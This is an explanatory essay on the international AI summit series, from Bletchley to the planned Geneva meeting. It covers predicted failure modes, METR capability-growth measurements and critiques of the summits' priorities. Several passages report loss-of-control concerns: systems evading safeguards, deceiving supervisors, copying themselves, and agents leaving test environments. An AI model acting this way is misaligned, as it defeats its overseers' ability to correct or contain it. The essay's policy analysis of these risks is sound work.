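# Why government AI summits can fail to address the risks of next-generation systems

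## What is an AI summit, and how was the first one expected to fail?

The AI summits are international meetings where government leaders, ministers, company executives, researchers and civil society groups discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and what to do about its risks. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028.

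Britain called the first summit with future systems in mind. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, the UK government warned that companies might soon release models "many times more powerful" than those on the market, with abilities that even their developers could not always predict. It called the subject "frontier AI". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 loses that status as better ones arrive. A next-generation system is one that people expect within the next few years, with abilities beyond those of current models. The British definition covered such systems because it included models that match or exceed the best of the day.

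The officials singled out two dangers. One was misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Six months later, ministers meeting in Seoul described loss of control in more detail. In the texts collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they wrote of systems that might evade their safeguards, deceive the people supervising them, or copy themselves without human permission.

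| Date | Host | Official name | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration; plan for governments to test new models; international scientific report |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by 16 organisations |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
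| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Still to come |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | Still to come |

The last two rows are based on announcements. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss president named Switzerland and the Emirates as the next hosts while in New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced the dates.

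Governments decide separately whether to sign each summit text. All 28 countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to the declaration, as did the European Union. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement the next day. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that China signed neither Seoul text but did sign in Paris. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries and the European and African Unions signed in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. New Delhi was the first of the meetings in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations as signatories,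 and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

### Who invites, who sets the agenda, who writes the text

The series has no charter or fixed membership, and that year's host government makes most of the decisions. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford policy memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, called it an "improvised sequence of summits" that depends heavily on the host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and extract commitments. They also noted that the first hosts knew a good deal about advanced AI and that later hosts might know less.

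A summit's organizers first decide whom to invite. The British government planned for about 100 participants at Bletchley, chosen from countries, companies and researchers that had already worked on the subject. Two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened talks with governments and AI companies in early September 2023. People who were not invited could contribute through workshops at bodies such as the Royal Society, or put questions to officials on social media. Those who are invited may not attend. A week before the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, had only just confirmed and the president of the European Commission had not, according to the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank.

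The host also sets the agenda. Britain published five objectives on 4 September 2023, beginning with a shared understanding of frontier risks, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other forums. Before the summit, it also issued a discussion paper that included scenarios for 2030, with a note that the paper did not represent government policy. France chose a much wider agenda for Paris: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The host also picks the summit's name. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality.

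Officials negotiate the final text long before the leaders arrive. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the timetable for the Paris statement. The European Commission told member states on 19 November 2024 that it intended to take part and endorse any resulting statements. On 2 December the Council, which represents the member states, authorised the Commission to negotiate. The Commission then brought drafts to a working party on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

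The Council of the European Union's version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is dated 7 February, before the heads of state met, but it already records that participants "gathered in Paris" and "have discussed" AI and energy. Its only blank was the number of countries, typed as "XX". Anyone who wanted a stronger text from Paris had to win the argument in January, because by the time the heads of state met, a government's main remaining choice was whether to sign.

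### What a summit can produce

Bletchley yielded every type of result that such a meeting can have, which makes it a convenient specimen.

The most visible outcome was a declaration, a text that governments endorse at a summit without taking on any legal duty. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together on understanding the risks.

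There were also voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company or government that no law enforces. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met in a smaller group with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not include China. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Such promises became more formal in Seoul, where sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to The Korea Times (2024), these commit a company not to develop highly advanced AI beyond human control if it cannot mitigate the risks.

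A summit can also be the occasion for launching a new institution. Britain used Bletchley to launch its AI Safety Institute. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, though some now have "security" or another word in their names instead of "safety". A government can create such a body without a summit, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already announced Britain's a week earlier, on 26 October. The summit gave the government a deadline and an audience, and the companies present said they would let the institute test models before release.

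The Bletchley summit also produced a mandate for further talks. The countries there backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two meetings. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight "more ambitious" topics for those meetings.

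None of this is law, so a government that signs a declaration and then does nothing has broken no rule. The European Commission filed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, from the digital policy project CADE, describes the Indian text as voluntary principles. To bind a company, a legislature or regulator has to act, or governments have to negotiate a treaty, as the Council of Europe was doing on AI at the time of Bletchley. Several participants at Bletchley argued that the existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One proposed that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, but both ideas were left for later.

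A summit can still influence law indirectly, but only if somebody with legal powers acts on the promises made there. Velasco and colleagues give the example of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which built on commitments that companies had made at the summits.

### Seven predictions of failure

The futurist David Wood published *Bletchley Park* (Wood, 2023) on his blog on 2 September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit and two days before Britain released its objectives for the meeting. The post describes seven failure modes, or ways a summit can miss its purpose. The list is one commentator's forecast, and Wood gave no probabilities and cited no study of past summits, only his experience of seeing similar initiatives "get side-tracked". He hoped his warning would help prevent these failures. The list is still useful because it is specific and he wrote it before anyone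 knew the outcome.

Wood's first concern was that participants would spend their time on today's AI and easy projections from it. He argued that as developers build larger systems, abilities emerge that nobody planned. Within two or three years, systems might have new ways of forecasting, surveilling, targeting and deceiving that could surprise even their most far-sighted makers. They would also still make mistakes and be vulnerable to hacking. A summit focused on current products would therefore prepare for the wrong risks. The British hosts shared Wood's premise, and their officials had also written that abilities were about to jump in ways that were hard to foresee. But Wood doubted that a room full of pundits and politicians would stay on the subject.

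He worried about happy talk because nobody gets the benefits of AI if a disaster comes first. He listed five ways a disaster could happen. Malicious people might use the technology. Well-meaning commercial or national rivals might race each other and cut corners on safety. Bad incentives might lead people to overlook faults in what they had built. Attackers might turn a well-designed system into a dangerous one. Finally, a system might follow its own logic to conclusions its designers never intended, which is the loss-of-control case.

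Wood was harshest about virtue signalling, by which he meant statements such as "We believe AI must be fair". He thought that hundreds of millions of lives might be at stake, and that time spent on agreeable principles was time lost to preventing a catastrophe. Many people rejected these priorities, and the Institute for Government recorded the opposite criticism of Bletchley, that it had a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Even someone who rejects Wood's priorities can accept part of his point, because a statement that AI must be fair or safe doesn't commit anyone to anything.

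Wood also warned against blindness to the upside, which is consistent with his complaint about happy talk. He used "happy talk" to mean vagueness about danger, and "blindness to the upside" to mean a failure to see how large the benefits could be. A speaker who praises AI for modest gains in office productivity does both. Wood's examples of large benefits were therapies that undo the bodily damage of ageing and an economy that AI runs on everyone's behalf. These are the most speculative claims in the post, and he gave no evidence for them. He wanted governments to work on making very powerful AI actively beneficial as well as safe.

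Wood thought most technology executives were well-intentioned, but that this did not make company assurances reliable. He argued that people find it hard to see a risk when their income depends on not seeing it, and harder still in the middle of fierce competition. He cited as examples the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, BP's Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of two NASA space shuttles and Boeing's 737 Max. He concluded that voluntary self-monitoring of safety standards would not be enough, and that a summit needed people in the room who could hold executives to account.

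The next expected failure was weak global engagement. Because the world's infrastructure is closely connected, an advanced system that goes wrong is unlikely to harm only one country. Any solution therefore needs a credible route to adoption everywhere, including in countries whose governments did not already agree.

Finally, he thought people underrate what governments can achieve. He called it a myth that only markets, armies or popular movements change things, and argued that a good mix of subsidies and penalties can alter how a whole industry behaves. He conceded that industrial policy often misfires through incompetence. His own example of NASA weakens his case slightly more than he acknowledged, since NASA is a government agency and its managers misjudged the shuttle's risks without any pressure from shareholders. Still, his view of governments completes his argument about companies,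 because if firms cannot judge their own safety, someone else must, and governments are the obvious candidate.

Wood did not say how to measure any of this. "Insufficient attention" to future systems is vague, so each prediction needs to be restated as a question that can be answered from documents.

| Failure mode | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Projections of today's AI | Did the text name a future capability and a response to it? | Declaration and follow-up papers |
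| Happy talk | Did the signatories describe specific dangers, or mostly benefits? | Declaration and programme |
| Virtue signalling | For each value they affirmed, did anyone promise an action by a date? | Declaration, clause by clause |
| Blindness to the upside | Did anyone set and fund a goal beyond what current products can do? | Announcements and budgets |
| Trust in company assurances | Did outsiders check the companies' promises, and did breaking one carry a cost? | Test reports and penalties |
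| Weak global engagement | Did the countries that build frontier models sign, and did others have a way to take part? | Lists of signatories; later adoption |
| Too little faith in government | Did a government pass a rule, spend money or set up a body as a result? | Laws, budgets and new agencies |

Some of these questions can be answered quickly, and others take years. The Seoul ministers' statement is an example for the question about future capabilities. The ministers named two abilities that could pose severe risks: helping someone to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also planned to identify risk thresholds (levels of danger or ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop) and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The statement therefore names specific capabilities, but whether the response was real depends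 on what happened after it, between May 2024 and February 2025. The question about government action is hard for a different reason, which is that it requires showing that a government acted "as a result" of a summit, and Britain might well have founded its institute without one.

### A more hopeful view

*The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published by the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House a week before the meeting, set a lower standard for success. It ruled out a new international regulatory framework because AI was advancing faster than experts had expected, private companies were building most of it, the United States and China were competing, and the international bodies founded after 1945 were struggling with older problems such as war and climate change. The summit and the new British institute could still count as a success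 if they spread a shared understanding of the major risks, helped governments that knew little about frontier AI, and began a process in which countries without much AI of their own had a proper voice. Another government agreeing to host the next meeting would be a further good sign.

The hope was that modest beginnings would lead to larger international efforts. Chatham House suggested that the British institute might grow into something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. It also described a scheme modeled on civil aviation, where an international body checks whether each state enforces agreed standards. Under this scheme, a few countries could adopt minimum rules for AI and restrict AI trade with states that did not join.

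Wood and Chatham House agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted to include countries beyond those usually involved, and Chatham House expected that regulation would have to bind the companies as well as draw on their knowledge. They differed partly on which goals can be achieved together. Chatham House observed that every system of international rules trades inclusiveness against speed, and wide support against the power to enforce. Wood wanted quick worldwide adoption and serious accountability for the companies, without acknowledging these trade-offs. Fewer governments will sign a rule strict enough to satisfy him on accountability.

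Bletchley did well by Chatham House's tests almost at once. China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia were among the countries that signed its declaration, and the summit had a scientific report in preparation and two future hosts. Whether it did well by Wood's tests is much less clear, because the participants put off the strongest proposals. Which standard is fairer depends on how much time there was to act. A first step is worth a good deal if the second comes before the systems it concerns. The Chair's Summary reports that participants described "a narrow window" for action, with considerably more powerful models due the following year.

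## Why do talks about today's systems crowd out those coming next?

A minister preparing for a summit has good reasons to talk about AI that already exists, because its victims can describe what happened to them. *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, which Marsh wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, gave examples in the week after the Bletchley summit. They included harmful software decisions about welfare payments, credit scores and students' education; workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic content for ChatGPT; and a Google data centre that risked making droughts worse in Quilicura, Chile. Problems like these usually belong to an existing ministry, with officials who know the field. A model that hasn't been built has no victims yet, and it is often unclear which ministry should handle its risks.

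The case for acting on future systems rests on forecasts, and forecasters disagree in public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some warnings from autumn 2026. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine called such a short deadline an outlier even among people who fear these outcomes, and noted that many of their premises are hotly contested. A minister who wants money to help people wrongly denied benefits can bring the case files, but it is much harder to ask for money based on a probability that other experts dispute.

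Officials also cannot see much of the evidence that might settle the matter. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers thought AI's help with the research accounted for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

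The models behind this acceleration were not public either. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October 2026. An official who judges AI by a public chatbot may therefore be judging a model its maker has already surpassed.

Long preparation makes the problem worse. Negotiators finished the Paris text before the leaders arrived, and the Swiss government started earlier for Geneva. On 25 June 2025, almost exactly two years before the opening, it told two ministries to begin preparing, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). In August 2026 the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced two priorities: seizing AI's opportunities for prosperity, and fostering trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither priority singles out systems that do not exist yet. The hosts can still add them,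 but officials will already have spent months preparing for other topics.

### How much changes between summits

One way to estimate how far AI moves while officials prepare is to look at the length of the tasks it can complete. In January 2026, METR (2026) published results from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task it had measured or estimated how long a skilled person would need. It then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's predicted chance of success is

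1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours.

If the horizon doubles every d months and two summits are g months apart, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) between them. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019, and of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. The table applies doubling times of seven and four months to the summit calendar.

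| Period | Length in months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 6.6 | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Seoul to Paris | 8.7 | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16 | 4.9-fold | 16-fold |
| Start of Swiss preparations to Geneva | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |

The gap between summits has grown every time, while AI progress by this measure has sped up. METR's shortest estimate of the doubling time, 89 days for models since 2024, would mean roughly 45-fold growth between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. That figure depends heavily on the rate chosen, and the trend may still break even though it has lasted several years.

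We can check the calculation against the year between the Paris and New Delhi summits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the month of the Paris summit, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month of the New Delhi summit, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The horizon grew twelvefold, more than the eightfold growth that a four-month doubling time implies. An official who drafted a text in December 2025 with the best measured model in mind would have been thinking of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was a little over five hours. The best measured horizon had more than doubled by the time of the summit.

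The exact numbers are less certain than they look. In a March post about its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said it had just corrected a mistake that inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the January table. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the growth since Paris about sevenfold.

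In another check, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6 had the strange effect of lowering its estimated horizon to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper. The 50% reliability standard is also lenient. At 80%, the same model's horizon was only about an hour.

The suite was particularly weak on long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, within three months of the New Delhi summit, the best-known measure of AI progress could no longer reliably measure the best models. That month METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice, still on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

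METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish was now doubling about every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier trend fairly well, since 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every four months, gives about 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed in between. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would reach nearly five working weeks by the Geneva summit.

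A 16-fold longer horizon does not make a model 16 times as capable or as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. All the growth between the Paris and New Delhi summits was above 30 minutes, so it probably reflects a real gain in ability on this kind of task.

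### Did the new systems surprise the experts?

In September 2023 Wood claimed that AI two or three years later would probably surprise even the most far-sighted developers. AI has changed a lot since then. GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached just under two hours by February 2026, but METR measured twelve hours. Some of that growth crossed the easy stretch that Fithian identified. METR introduced its measure only in March 2025, so developers in 2023 had no such trend to compare with. We would need forecasts that experts wrote down beforehand to find out whether they were surprised.

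Some of these forecasts were much too slow. One team used data up to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. This ability matters for safety because people supervising a model can check its written reasoning for signs of trouble. The team's median prediction was that this task length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. It then tested GPT-6 Astra and estimated in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* that the model could probably handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of the team's wider range, 8 minutes, was above its prediction for 2028.

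The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with good track records, also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was underestimating progress. The acceleration at Anthropic surprised people too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier pace.

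Greenblatt had previously erred in the other direction. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) recalled that he had found reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, the new leader, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, though it fell just short on METR's private tasks alone.

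*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Commenters in a LessWrong forum thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that its curve required a four-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. One called this strong evidence against the scenario's model of accelerating progress. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam put Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the scenario was only a few months early on this point and the commenter had dismissed it too soon.

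The fast forecasts look much worse when compared with everyday work. Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to calculate the length of tasks that their AI models completed successfully 80% of the time. It was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and impossible requests. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* overestimated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold.

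OpenAI's data show rapid improvement from this lower base. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is therefore a few hours at most on the company's real research, while the benchmark suggests a working week. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models.

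Current models are also weak at judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

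Wood was right that well-informed people would misjudge the next systems, though some erred by expecting too much. If summit planners wait for forecasters to agree, the next system may arrive first, and if they prepare for a single date, they will probably choose the wrong one. Planning for several possible speeds makes more sense, though such a plan is harder to fit into a short declaration.

### The case that Bletchley looked too far ahead

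Many critics of Bletchley saw the opposite problem from the one Wood feared. A month before the summit, McBride (2023) argued in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* that the summit's concern with existential risk had no basis in reality. McBride, an Oxford lecturer in AI and government, accepted that new models could help people with bad intentions, but saw no reason to believe that AI would end civilisation in the near future. He thought a small group of people and organisations, many connected with the effective altruism movement, had gained too much influence over the agenda.

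McBride also doubted that the chosen risks needed a summit. The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies to test their systems for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks. Limiting the summit to misuse and loss of control would also make it irrelevant to much of what AI was already doing. Civil society groups similarly complained about the focus on speculative catastrophes in an open letter that year.

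Marsh also pointed to an imbalance of power. He didn't object to governments studying new risks, but he thought these risks already had wealthy sponsors and the attention of journalists, who like a dramatic story. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year lobbying the EU, while the European AI & Society Fund, a major funder of civil society work on AI, spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. In his view, governments could have balanced this by giving attention to people who had little of it, and the harms done to those people called for better enforcement of existing human rights, which doesn't depend on forecasts.

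A more recent version of the argument concerns blame. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an article for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and linguist Emily M. Bender (2026) objected to the phrase "runaway models". They think it blames a product for what a company did, and that the real problem in the hacking incidents of 2026 was poor security. If they are right, a summit that discusses how AI might escape human control puts too little blame on the people who built and released it.

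The poor record of the boldest forecasts strengthens these serious objections, but much of the case for Bletchley remains. McBride's reply to predictions of extinction does not rule out smaller disasters from misuse or loss of control, which were also on the agenda. Marsh's comparison of budgets is weaker than it looks, because technology companies lobby on many subjects, so the €113 million does not measure support for work on catastrophic risk. The incidents that Gebru and Bender discuss show that AI agents can do damage nobody asked for. Better security would be a sensible response whether one blames the agents or the company.

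On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the British hosts divided the participants among eight roundtables. Three covered misuse, unpredictable advances in ability, and loss of control. A fourth was about the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections, bias and inequality. The other four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The smaller meeting on the second day was about testing the companies' next models.

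The summit gave present harms only a small place, so McBride and Marsh described it more accurately than anyone who accused it of dwelling on current products. Whether giving present harms so little attention was a mistake depends partly on what was happening elsewhere. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended the focus on frontier AI by saying that global discussions had included no in-depth work solely on that subject. Marsh replied that plenty of well-funded organisations worked on it. Both could be right if she meant governments and he meant private groups.

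The EU was already finishing its AI Act, which Marsh praised, with some reservations, for dealing with immediate harms. The two-day Bletchley meeting on frontier AI was a reasonable addition to that work, though it would have been a poor substitute. Wood's criticism fits Geneva's announced priorities much better than it fits Bletchley.

### Tools for both concerns

Discussions of current and next-generation systems compete for time, because a summit has a limited number of sessions and a minister can absorb only so many briefings. They compete less over what governments should do afterwards, because some of the same tools would help with both.

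Testing is one of them. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in transport or welfare, to meet certain standards. Marsh shared a common worry that companies would be able to assess themselves behind closed doors. He thought government testers could check the companies' claims, since companies had promised at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. But this work is quite different from testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, which can be done by questioning the model in a laboratory before release. To find out whether a model treats welfare claimants unfairly, testers need to see how an agency uses it and whom it turns down. An institute that hires only for laboratory testing will be bad at this, so Marsh wanted the new AI safety institutes to recruit staff for both.

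Incident reporting could bring the two sides closer together. A public office that receives reports of wrongly refused benefits could also receive reports of AI agents leaving their test environments. In both cases, investigators would want to know which system was involved, what it did, who noticed, and how the operator responded. A record of near misses would also reduce the disadvantage future risks face by giving officials present-day evidence of what more capable systems might do. Officials could compare this evidence with the forecasts and with the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that grew out of Bletchley.

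Liability has a similar appeal. A company that must pay for the damage its products do has a reason to be careful with both its current model and the next one. People who fear rogue AI can support liability, and so can people who think talk of rogue AI is an excuse. But it works best for harms small enough to compensate. No company could pay for the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, and a court can order payment only after the harm has happened. For dangers of that size, governments need rules that apply earlier, such as risk thresholds, and they will have to spend some summit time on systems that nobody has used yet.

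## Why did the summits in Paris and New Delhi turn to promoting AI?

Britain made next-generation systems the focus of the Bletchley summit but had no way to make later hosts keep that focus, and the French and Indian governments had other aims for their summits. India's IT ministry summed up the New Delhi summit by citing attendance of about 600,000 and expected investment of more than $200 billion, the news agency ANI (2026) reported.

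### What a host stands to gain

A government that hosts a summit spends money and political effort on it and wants results it can show at home. Investment is ideal because it involves a large sum and a specific location, and a company can announce it at the summit. Safer frontier models are much harder to show off because the whole world shares the benefit, companies in other countries do most of the work, and success means that a disaster does not happen.

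The need to attract guests also pushes hosts toward promoting AI. Company heads bring investment and heads of state bring press coverage, but both can decline to attend. A week before the Bletchley summit, Britain was still waiting to hear from some of its most important guests. An organiser who fears poor attendance will offer executives a chance to present their plans and will hesitate to make them answer questions about dangerous products. The host can drop a difficult subject with few consequences, because a different government runs the next summit and nobody asks the previous host to account for what it left undone.

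The French organisers were open about hoping the summit would bring investment to Europe's AI sector, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the change of name from "safety" to "action" in an interview that Tech Policy Press quoted. She thought talk of safety tended to focus on risks and hold people back. After two summits, she also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

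India's organisers had similar aims. Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's AI programme, said in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that one of three main goals was to present India as a provider of AI services to the world. Apar Gupta (2026), an Indian lawyer who campaigns for digital rights, argued in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that the government also wanted to show Prime Minister Narendra Modi as a global leader and turn that image into national pride. Gupta is an opponent guessing at motives, but the commercial part of his account is close to Singh's stated goal.

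The wish for prestige does not always lead a host to promote AI. Britain also wanted prestige, and it had a strong group of safety researchers to display. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the London defence think tank RUSI, suggested that Britain could use its safety expertise as a competitive advantage in the AI race. France had Mistral, its best-known AI company, and India had an enormous market. Hosts tend to build the summit around what they have to offer, so its subject can change completely when a new country takes over. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, complained of an agenda that "bends erratically to the will of individual state and corporate actors".

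### Paris, February 2025

France spread the event over six days, starting with a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February and a weekend of cultural events for the public (French Foreign Ministry, *AI Action Summit*). The summit proper opened on 10 February at the Grand Palais in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 40 heads of state and government attended, along with hundreds of founders and executives. The official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports that more than 700 people and organisations joined the summit's working groups and that the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

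Macron said that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France, and he repeated the figure often on stage, according to the German broadcaster DW. He promised to handle AI projects the way France had handled Notre-Dame cathedral, which it rebuilt in five years after a fire. Much of the sum was still tentative. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025) reported that it included €20 billion that the Canadian investor Brookfield intended to spend and financing from the United Arab Emirates that might reach €50 billion. Together, those two items make up almost two-thirds of the total. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, then announced a €200 billion plan for European AI.

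At the Paris summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." Axios' *“Don't miss out” replaces “doom is nigh” at Paris' AI summit* (2025) described this as the consistent message in the hall over three days. A newspaper column, *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025), reported that the organisers had invited speakers to promote AI's potential in fields such as medicine and climate science.

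The International AI Safety Report had come out shortly before the Paris summit but got little attention there. According to three accounts, the organisers kept it out of the main programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote a first-hand account in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, said that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* also describes a side event in a back room, while executives had the main stage. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it one of many side events.

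Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participating organisations hastily arranged safety sessions outside the venue, in hotels around Paris, where they presented new security threats and the companies' safety frameworks (published accounts of which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them). He is the only one of these writers to mention the hotels, but Campos and Touzet also found that safety work was missing from the main programme. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks in time for Paris, yet the French programme had no place for them to report back. Campos and Touzet thought the side events, which were held separately from the speeches about investment, showed real progress in research on managing AI risks.

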